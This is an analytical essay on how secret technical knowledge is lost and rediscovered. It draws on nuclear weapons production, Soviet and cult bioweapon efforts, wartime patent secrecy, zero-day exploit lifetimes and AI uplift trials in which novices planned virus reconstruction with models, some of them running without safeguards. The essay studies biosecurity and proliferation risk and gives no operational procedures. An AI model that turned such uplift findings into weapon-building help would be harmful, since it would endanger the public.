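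Good archives help less than one might expect in recovering lost technical knowledge. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores in American warheads between 1952 and 1989. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall 2020) reports that the plant documented its work throughout, and that hundreds of boxes of its reports, notebooks and procedures are in a vault in Denver. Ritchie cites an estimate from the 1990s that moving the plant's work elsewhere would take at least 12 years. Los Alamos delivered its first core for the stockpile in 2007, 18 years after production at Rocky Flats stopped. Low demand after the Cold War accounts for some of that gap, so it does not show exactly how long relearning took.

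All these examples come from the United States, which never stopped maintaining nuclear weapons. Ritchie distinguishes this decline, in which production stops but most people and facilities remain, from a deeper one in which they are gone too. No large nuclear power has disarmed and let two generations pass. South Africa comes closest, since it dismantled its few bombs around 1990, but it has not tried to rebuild them. The full thesis is therefore untested, and may remain so for a long time.

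### Biological weapons and the limits of money

Biological weapons are a useful comparison because they need no uranium or plutonium. Well-funded programmes still did not succeed easily, which suggests that documents, money and ordinary equipment are not enough.

The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people, and officials later moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that the new plant needed several years and the help of experienced specialists to produce a working weapon, even though it had received written procedures for something its parent organisation already made. Secrecy made the work harder because managers kept teams apart,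 and scientists often could not consult colleagues who had already solved the same problem.

In 2002 a laboratory in New York announced that it had built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and many commentators concluded that anyone could now do the same from the published paper. Kathleen Vogel interviewed the scientists and found that part of the work depended on craft skills that even people in the field had trouble learning.

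Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had scientifically trained members and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Starting in 1990, it tried repeatedly to use biological weapons. In 1993 it released what it thought was anthrax from a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, in part because the cult had used a harmless strain. Its scientists worked in haste under leaders who valued loyalty above competence, and they had no experienced colleague to correct their mistakes.

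The cult was still dangerous after this failure. It had a capable chemist and was more successful with chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring many more. A group's lack of skill may protect the public from one weapon but not from another.

The Soviet difficulties were also temporary. The Stepnogorsk plant eventually worked, so its managers' lack of know-how delayed them by years, and a state could wait that long. Aum is a single badly run group, and the next one may not make the same mistakes. These cases also date from before laboratories could buy many of today's kits and services. They are good evidence that documents and money did not guarantee success in the twentieth century, but weaker evidence of how much protection the same obstacles give now.

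American officials took skill seriously after the Soviet Union collapsed. Ritchie notes that they helped set up science centres in Moscow and Kiev to give former weapons scientists other work and therefore less reason to sell what they knew, which document security alone could not have done.

### How quickly organisations forget

Economists have measured forgetting in ordinary manufacturing, where companies keep precise records of labour time. Workers usually get faster with experience, and the standard model assumes that this experience never fades. Lanier Benkard tested that assumption in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), using data on the labour used to build nearly every Lockheed L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner of the 1970s and early 1980s. When Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, each aircraft took more hours to build, even though the company had built far more of them by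 then.

Benkard explained this by letting experience decay. In a simplified annual form, if *E* is the company's stock of experience at the start of a year and *q* is the number of aircraft it builds during that year, next year's stock is

0.61*E* + *q*.

The company lost about 39 percent of its accumulated experience each year and had to keep building to replace it. If it built nothing, half of its experience would be gone in about 17 months. Layoffs and staff turnover are the most likely causes of this loss.

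If each doubling of experience cuts the hours needed to build an aircraft by 20 percent, a common figure in manufacturing, then a company that loses 39 percent of its experience in an idle year would need only about 17 percent more hours per aircraft. Ten idle years would multiply the hours nearly fivefold. The second figure stretches the model well beyond Benkard's data, because Lockheed never stopped for ten years, but it illustrates how a long break could make a familiar product feel almost new.

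Linda Argote and colleagues (1990) studied the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War and calculated that only about 3 percent of a yard's experience would survive a year without production. Peter Thompson (2007) used better data on the same ships and found that roughly half to two-thirds would survive, which is close to Benkard's result. The first study's low figure probably came from the way it measured output and labour.

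These studies measure efficiency, and none of the companies forgot how to build an aircraft or a ship. A fivefold rise in labour could ruin a commercial manufacturer, but a government that badly wanted a weapon might pay for the extra labour. The extra time and failed attempts could stop a small group that has a fixed budget and risks arrest.

### Greek fire and Roman concrete

Greek fire, a burning liquid that Byzantine ships sprayed at their enemies from the 670s on, is a famous example of a lost technique. The emperors guarded it closely, and in the tenth century Constantine VII warned his son never to share it with foreigners, whatever they offered. The historian Alex Roland (1992) argues that the Byzantines let so few people know the whole process that they eventually lost it themselves. It had dropped out of accounts of Byzantine warfare by the time crusaders captured Constantinople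 in 1204.

Secrecy therefore probably contributed to the loss of Greek fire, though the Byzantine Empire may also have lost access to the oil it needed. Secrecy had contained the knowledge for a long time. In 812 the Bulgarians captured 36 of the devices that sprayed the liquid, along with a supply of it, but no record survives of their using them. Other armies had their own incendiary weapons, and gunpowder later made Greek fire unimportant. In 2002 the historian John Haldon and colleagues built a working device that used crude oil. It showed that the Byzantine accounts were plausible, but without a surviving sample or recipe nobody can tell how close it came to the original.

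Builders used concrete across the Roman empire, and its recipe was never secret. The architect Vitruvius described the ingredients in a book that scholars were still copying in the Middle Ages. The technique declined in western Europe because the state that paid for harbours, baths and great domes had collapsed, along with the supply of materials and the steady work that trained builders. Medieval masons used simpler mortars. From the eighteenth century on, engineers developed new cements that suited most purposes as well or better.

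Even so, researchers are still working out why some Roman concrete has lasted so well in the sea. In 2023 Admir Masic and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the Romans had often mixed the ingredients in a way that Vitruvius did not describe, which helped cracks seal themselves. His book had been available throughout, but as with Fogbank, the instructions left out part of the method, and researchers found it only through chemical analysis of the surviving product.

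### When knowledge disappears

The cases suggest that four conditions of unequal importance make a loss more likely: few people hold the knowledge, the records are poor, nobody practises it, and nobody wants the result.

| Case | Holders | Records | Why practice stopped | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | One plant | Few | No demand after the early 1990s | About 8 years after the decision to restart |
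| Plutonium cores | Mainly one plant | Hundreds of boxes | Plant stopped production in 1989 | First core for the stockpile in 2007 |
| Greek fire | A small group | No known recipe | Uncertain | A plausible imitation |
| Roman concrete | Builders across an empire | A published book | Collapse of demand and supply | Good substitutes, original method partly understood |

Roman concrete faded even though many people knew how to make it and a description had been published, so a technique can fade without secrecy or missing documents. In every case, people had stopped practising. A skill is at greater risk when this happens if few people have it and records are poor, because a handful of retirements may be enough to end it and successors have less to start from. Whether the loss lasts depends on demand. American laboratories worked out what was wrong with the new Fogbank because the navy needed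 the warheads, while medieval builders had little reason to look for the Roman method.

Secrecy also makes knowledge easier to lose because fewer people have it, so the secrets a government guards best are the ones it is most likely to forget. Because Fogbank was classified, no private company or university could have kept the skill of making it alive while the government neglected it.

Dangerous knowledge that has already spread rarely meets these conditions. Thousands of computers hold copies of the 1918 influenza genome, and anyone can install and run a published cipher without practice. The skill needed to turn such information into a weapon might still fade, but only where few people use that skill for other purposes. Nuclear weapons design comes fairly close to this. Much of biology doesn't, because hospitals, universities and drug companies train new people in its basic techniques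 every year.

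## Experiments on what outsiders can rebuild, with and without AI

In most historical cases, outsiders had several kinds of help, including spies, hired experts and published hints, so it is hard to tell how far they would have got alone. Experimenters can test this by setting people a task and allowing them only public sources. An American weapons laboratory did this for the atomic bomb in the 1960s. More recently, AI companies and independent researchers have run similar trials in biology, also giving some participants an AI model to measure uplift.

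### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964, four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts worried about the next, which they called the "Nth country". The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know whether such a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains declassified records, has published new documents on the laboratory's experiment.

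That spring the laboratory gave the job to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team had to produce a credible design for a weapon that would change a small country's standing abroad even if the country built only a few. They could read anything unclassified and use the laboratory's computers.

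A committee supervised the physicists, but they could communicate with it only in writing. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that they might otherwise have learned from an expert's raised eyebrows that they were on the right track. The precaution was sensible, since a hint of that kind apparently helped France develop its hydrogen bomb. The physicists also needed security clearances, because the born-secret rule covered their own design.

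The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists had a first design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three man-years of work. They had chosen a harder type of bomb over a simpler one, partly because it was a more appealing problem. Two Livermore scientists who reviewed the design called this a logical choice for a scientist, but said a real government might care more about quick results. The experiment ended in the spring of 1967 with a hypothetical test.

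### Would the bomb have worked?

The laboratory called the experiment a success. Frank told officials at later briefings that everything else about it was secret, except that the physicists had used only unclassified sources. A State Department notice of one briefing described the result as a "workable nuclear weapons design". Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling him that the bomb's force would have been of the same order of magnitude as that of the Hiroshima bomb.

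In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) thinks people should stop citing the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. Censors removed most of the Livermore reviewers' critique, but in the surviving sentences the reviewers report that the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein also points out that "the same order of magnitude" could cover a wide range of yields. He suspects that the bomb would have produced a few kilotons at most, compared with about 15 at Hiroshima.

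The documents released in 2025 weaken his case a little. When he wrote, the best evidence of success was Dobson's memory of a remark. Frank made his statement at the time of the project, and he knew the laboratory's calculations. But he was describing his own project, and by "success" he may have meant only that the physicists had produced a serious design. The State Department official was presumably repeating an earlier briefing. The calculations that could settle the question are still secret.

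Even if the bomb would have worked, the three men were not typical outsiders. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory selected its recruits strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory and reported possible security leaks in the laboratory and in the open literature, though censors have removed the details.

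The physicists also knew that a bomb could work, which their predecessors at Los Alamos had not known for certain. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, quotes General Groves's 1945 testimony that the "big secret" was "that the thing went off". The physicists themselves mentioned this advantage, along with the large scientific literature published since the war.

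They did not make anything either. An appendix to their report put the cost of the reactor and processing plants at about $60 million, with running costs of $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred. The design had taken three man-years, so a country that stole a design would have saved only a small part of the total effort. The experiment cannot show how much time the secrets would have saved, because the laboratory did not give a second team the classified files and compare the two teams.

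### Plans written with AI

Most trials of AI in biology have a comparison group, but like the Livermore experiment they usually end with a document. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest trial, in which 20 novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Half used Beam, which its developer had not yet released, and half used Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The developer wanted to know whether releasing Beam would give novices more help than they could already get.

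The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. Eight of the ten people using Kimi and nine of the ten using Beam scored zero, so two people earned all of the Kimi group's points. Because no group worked without AI, the trial cannot measure how much AI helps, though it suggests that most novices make no progress on such a plan in an afternoon.

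Anthropic reported a trial in April 2026 in which the participants were better trained and had more time. They were biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons, and they had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve used Claude Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed, ten used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders checked each protocol at 18 points where a mistake would make the procedure fail.

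The biologists using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 such mistakes, and those using Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than the internet group's. But even the best protocol contained two fatal mistakes, so none would have worked as written. Anthropic added that there would still be a significant gap between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts.

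Non-experts did no better with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that five teams of three had used it to plan a biological attack. Reviewers found critical gaps in every plan, although the teams said the model had helped moderately or a lot with most stages. They said it helped least with acquiring and producing the agent.

In its 2025 trials, Anthropic had also found that AI improved plans without making them good enough. That spring, people who used Claude Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for people with only the internet. Each group had about ten members. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put that model under stricter safeguards. In a later trial, ten people used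 Claude Opus 4.5 to write a virus protocol and made an average of 5.6 fatal mistakes. The group using the newer Opus 4.6 in 2026 made more, possibly because they could spread the work over only three days instead of four. With groups this small, such differences are weak evidence of which model is more dangerous.

Older planning studies are mainly of historical interest because they tested models much weaker than today's. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild benefit that was not statistically significant, and that a RAND study found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

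Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on problems that people could solve entirely at a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets of biology problems, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had experts' scores for four of the sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

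The comparison with experts overstates how well the novices did, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. Some of the questions were also available online. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. A novice who cannot judge an answer may reject a good one or ask for the wrong thing, so a model's test score can overstate how much it will help a novice.

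### Eight weeks in a laboratory

According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, by early 2025 one OpenAI model was outperforming 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A non-profit called Active Site ran a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 to test whether novices could turn such answers into laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, reports the results.

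The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received training only in safety and in using AI models, and they had to choose their own materials from a list. A randomly chosen half had only the internet, while the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

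Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Hong and colleagues had registered this measure in advance, and the staff who judged the samples did not know who had used AI, so the result would have been hard to bias.

But nine successes are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The confidence interval ranges from a three-quarters reduction in the success rate with AI to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

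Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

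Forecasters overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 27 percent success with AI and 12 percent without it.

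### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Many people took the trial as confirmation that tacit knowledge still protects the public, since AI could explain the work but not do it. Participants' ratings gave this view some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because someone who has never handled living cells would rather watch a person do it. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI also came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

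*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, argues that the models caused many of the failures. The researchers went back to the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task, in which participants first had to work out at a computer which pieces to join. In the original analysis, 56 people had asked for the right pieces but only 12 of them had gone on to succeed, which suggested that the rest had failed because of poor lab technique.

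Many of the 56, however, had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Others had the right pieces but the wrong method. Only 29 people made their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 percent, about twice the rate based on the original count.

That 41 percent probably overestimates how well the whole group would have done with good advice, because people who recognized a model's mistakes were presumably more able than average and might also have been better at lab work. Still, the analysis shows that the trial tested more than hand skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial to find more uplift, but they compared only the models' answers and did not test new groups of novices.

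Collins found that laser builders needed personal contact with someone who had already succeeded. In the Cambridge trial, however, nine novices completed the core tasks without a teacher, and five of them had no AI either. The comparison is loose, because the novices were doing routine procedures with commercial supplies and had videos, which convey some of what a paper leaves out. But it suggests that personal contact matters less once a technique is common and many people have described it.

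In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) rank laboratory skills by how long a novice needs to learn them. Simple manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it, running a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that no manual covers takes years. They argue that people who rely on tacit knowledge as a safeguard lump these skills together, although the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic ones.

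Part of their evidence is the number of people with such skills, including about 131,500 who received American degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. But most of those graduates had teachers and a working laboratory, and more than nine in ten of the Cambridge novices failed to finish in eight weeks without a teacher. The more important question is whether basic skills are enough to produce a dangerous result. Outsiders can hardly check this, because publishing a detailed proof would also give readers a guide.

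### Coaching, troubleshooting and automation

AI might help people turn a plan into a working result by coaching them as they work. It seems to have done this a little in the Cambridge trial, since it got people started sooner and helped them grow cells, a task for which they could ask for step-by-step instructions. But participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least, and 40 percent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work.

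Troubleshooting is harder, because the user must first notice that something has gone wrong. Two exercises that Anthropic ran in 2026 suggest that AI can already supply much of an expert's judgement in planning. Small teams of biologists, each paired with people skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. In the first exercise, in June, two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Experts estimated that such work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team tested this by working without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs.

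Anthropic also found that expertise still matters for catching errors. Its *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model gave over-optimistic plans and dismissed real obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. A novice in a laboratory would carry them forward too, and might spend weeks on a plan that could never work.

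In November OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw results from routine experiments, because tests built on the polished figures in scientific papers may leave out the failed runs and ambiguous images that laboratory workers deal with every day. If models become good at reading such results, a novice could photograph a failed experiment and learn what went wrong, which would replace some of the judgement that Jia and colleagues say takes years to acquire.

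Automation could remove the need for manual laboratory skill, as it has in copying DNA. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting the model to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed experiments, the robots carried them out, and the results guided the next round. This process cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. Someone who wanted to misuse this method would still need access to the robots, and a company that rents them out can check what its customers are making.

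Developers have started to test for this too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much laboratory work OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself on three harmless organisms. However, the laboratory was simulated, and a simulation contains only the failures its designers thought to include, so it would have left out a problem like the Fogbank makers' missing impurity.

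### Short trials and ageing models

All these experiments replace the real task with a shorter or safer one. The table compares how long participants had, what they produced and what was missing.

| Experiment | Time allowed or used | What people produced | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | About 3 man-years | A bomb design | A comparison group, materials and manufacture |
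| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 5 hours | A plan | A group without AI, laboratory work |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 16 hours | A protocol | Laboratory work |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 13 hours | Answers and computer code | Laboratory work |
| Hong and colleagues | 156 hours | Cells, DNA and a harmless virus | Buying materials, equipping a laboratory, joining the steps into one project |

A short trial may underestimate what a patient person could do. The Cambridge novices had the equivalent of about four full-time weeks, and more of them might have succeeded in a year. On the other hand, they had a well-equipped laboratory, legal supplies and no reason to hide.

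Testing one step at a time can also make uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose a project has ten steps and a novice has a 70 percent chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8 percent. If AI raises the chance at each step to 80 percent, the chance of completing all ten rises to 0.8¹⁰, or about 10.7 percent. A trial of any single step would find an improvement of only a seventh, even though the chance of finishing had almost quadrupled. AI can also reduce the chance of finishing to zero by confidently giving bad advice on one step. In real projects, a failed step matters less than in this example because people can usually repeat it.

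Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. During the eight-week trial in Cambridge, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the AI group got access to both partway through. The results came out six months after the trial ended, and by November Rodriguez and colleagues were attributing them partly to mistakes that newer models no longer made. No one seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with any 2026 model.

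SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, found mixed changes from earlier models on biology tests and no distinct step up. But those earlier models were well ahead of the ones in the Cambridge trial, so the trial's estimate of uplift is already out of date. The internet group's result should stay useful for longer. About one novice in fifteen completed the core tasks without any AI, using public sources and a good laboratory for eight weeks, and future trials will need that figure as a baseline for measuring what AI adds.

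## Measured delays between first discovery and wider possession

Most experiments on what outsiders can rebuild took hours or weeks, and the longest took about three man-years. Many secrets last much longer, so researchers have had to measure the delay in real cases: American patents the government kept secret during the Second World War, national projects to build nuclear weapons, software flaws, and the gap between the best closed AI models and open-weight ones.

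### Patents kept secret in wartime

In July 1940 Congress gave the US patent office the power to order inventors to keep their applications secret. Technical staff from four agencies reviewed the applications, and a recommendation from any one agency was enough for an order. Inventors could not appeal, and soon those who disclosed their inventions despite an order risked two years in prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the office issued about 11,200 orders, or one for roughly every 25 patents filed. In the category that included radar, the orders covered a quarter to a third of patents filed between 1942 and 1944.

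Most of the secrecy orders ended on the same day, November 30, 1945, which makes them unusually easy to study. Officials had lifted some of the others earlier, and fewer than 800 stayed in force, most of them on nuclear energy. Inventors who applied in 1940 might have had to keep silent for five years, while those who applied in 1945 had to for only a few months. Gross found records of 8,475 secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after the war.

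To test whether the secrets had been kept, Gross tracked the words used to describe them. He listed 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents, and searched for them in the text of other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Before 1945, the words from secret patents were no more common than the other new words. Their use then jumped and stayed high. In the books, the use of words from applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret did not jump.

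This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of print. It can't show whether a foreign spy had copied a drawing or a German engineer had built the same device. Military secrecy covered many of the same subjects, so some of the inventions would have stayed out of print without the patent orders. Because the government ended the secrecy itself, nobody can tell how long it would otherwise have lasted.

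The secrecy orders also held back American inventors. Because officials had selected the more important inventions for secrecy, Gross compared patents kept secret for a long time with those kept secret only briefly, rather than with open patents, and allowed for differences between fields and years. Among secret patents from companies and inventors without wartime research contracts, those filed in 1945, which were secret for less time, were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference was clearest in citations from inventions three or four years later, then faded. Gross concludes that the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions but did not permanently lose the ideas.

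Businesses with a high share of secret applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government contracts. Du Pont, the chemical company with the most secrecy orders, listed almost no products using the new terms from secret patents in its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

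### Nuclear projects slowed down as secrets came out

By MacKenzie's dates, countries that started later did not build a nuclear weapon much faster, although more had been published by then. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), also counted the projects that failed, and found that later ones did worse. He made a few corrections to a widely used list of nuclear projects by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way, and counted 17 countries whose leaders had decided to build a bomb. He measured the time from that decision to the first successful test or, in rare cases, to a usable but untested weapon.

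| Start of project | Projects | Successes | Years taken by successful projects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | 3, 4, 6, 6, 9, 10, 15 | 7.6 |
| 1970 or later | 10 | 3 | 5, 18, 29 | 17.3 |

The fall in the success rate is unlikely to be due to chance. If the starting date made no difference, the probability that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes would be 120 in 19,448, or about 0.6 percent. This calculation counts Iran as a failure, although Hymans left its outcome open. Iran still had no known bomb in 2026, 41 years after the start date he gives.

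The evidence that successful projects slowed down is weaker, because it comes from only three later cases. They took 17 years on average, but without North Korea the average would fall to 11.5. South Africa took five years, which was faster than most of the early projects. The 17-year average also excludes the seven projects after 1970 that never produced a bomb, so it does not describe the typical project of that period, which failed.

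Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable, since governments hide when their projects began and researchers disagree about what counts as a serious project. He excluded Argentina, for example, because his research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project. He reports that other lists show the same trends.

Several obvious explanations for the slowdown do not fit well. Most of the later countries had run a research reactor for years before they began, while the first three started when the field was new. Lack of money does not seem to be the main reason. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans notes that the countries that failed started, on average, with higher incomes per person than those that succeeded. Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade without making any highly enriched uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may have made projects harder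 to hide, but Hymans points out that inspections were feeble until the early 1990s, and projects had slowed down well before then.

Hymans blames bad management. In his view, the early projects worked because scientists and engineers could make technical decisions themselves, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Many later projects belonged to governments in which one powerful man could overrule the experts and reward loyalty over competence. Iraq's scientists began with enthusiasm, but years of distrust and interference wore it down. China succeeded despite having the same kind of government under Mao, which Hymans credits to Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, who protected the experts from politics and finished three years ahead of schedule.

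This agrees with what happened in the Soviet biological weapons programme, where managers kept apart scientists who could have helped each other. But it is hard to test, because a historian who knows that a project failed will easily find signs of bad management. The kind of country seeking a bomb had also changed. By 1970 several of the strongest industrial states had nuclear weapons, and others, such as Japan and West Germany, had chosen to do without. Most of the countries still trying were poorer and less industrialised. Seventeen cases are too few to separate the effect of this change from that of management.

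The figures show that the other difficulties these countries faced outweighed any help they got from published information. The information may still have been useful, since later projects might have taken even longer without it.

### How long software flaws stay secret

Someone who knows of a flaw in a computer program needs little else to use it. A "zero-day" is a flaw that the program's maker has not yet repaired, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Intelligence agencies keep some exploits for spying. If others are unlikely to find the same flaw, an agency can argue that keeping it secret does the public little harm.

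*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, analysed more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, obtained from a source given the name BUSBY. More than half of the underlying flaws were still publicly unknown. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after someone first discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months and a quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7 percent of the flaws in the stockpile.

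The average life and the yearly figure do not fit together in a simple survival model. If secrets ended at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, the share lost in the first year would be

1 − exp(−1/6.9),

or about 13 percent, more than twice the 5.7 percent that Ablon and Bogart report. They calculated the two figures differently. The average life comes from a survival analysis of the exploits, while the 5.7 percent is the median of a series of yearly counts and depends on how often the holder clears out flaws that have become known. When they treated all 14 years as one period, the overlap was 40 percent. Anyone who quotes only the yearly figure may therefore make these secrets seem safer than they were.

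BUSBY's exploits may not have been typical. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an employee of Exodus, a company that sells exploits, put the average life closer to one year and the maximum at three. Exploits BUSBY had bought from others also lasted only 1.4 years on average. A more basic problem, raised in Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, is that Ablon and Bogart could count only discoveries that became public, while critics of government stockpiles worry most about a foreign agency finding the same flaw and keeping it secret.

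*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public reports of 2,679 mostly serious flaws in four pieces of software to count how many a second, separate party had also reported. The overall share was 12.7 percent. It was 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

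Their original figures for the two browsers were about three percentage points higher. In Chrome's records, they had counted duplicates generated by Google's own testing software and repeated reports from the same person, and they corrected this three months later. Other errors make the estimated rate too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is available, so later discoveries mostly go uncounted. Some records also omit the second discoverer. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one person.

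The 12.7 percent is higher than RAND's 5.7 percent partly because Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had chosen to report, many of which were probably easy to find, while RAND studied flaws that skilled researchers had kept for their own use. A government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret would want to know how hard that flaw is to find, but Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that reliably predicted how long a flaw would last.

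### AI tools that find the same flaws

Both studies cover a period when people searched for flaws mostly by hand or with simpler tools. In 2026, developers of several large open-source projects reported that outsiders using AI were finding the same flaws at almost the same time.

Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, described a rise in reports in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in April. The team received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week during 2025, when the increase was mostly worthless AI output. By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. It was also receiving daily duplicates, in which two people had found the same flaw, which Tarreau said had "never happened before".

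Other projects had duplicates too. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, reported that several groups using AI were finding the same flaw during the embargo, the period when developers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once. That is 2.6 times the overall rate Herr and colleagues found, although it is one developer's rough estimate for one program.

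A larger number of searchers would raise the duplicate rate even if the tools were no better. Suppose that *n* people search independently and each has a probability *q* of finding a given flaw. The share of discovered flaws that at least two people find is

1 − *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ).

If each searcher has a 2 percent chance (*q*) of finding a given flaw, about 9 percent of the flaws found by ten searchers will be found by more than one of them. With fifty searchers, the share rises to about 42 percent. The real share could be higher still, because people who put similar questions to the same AI model are not searching independently.

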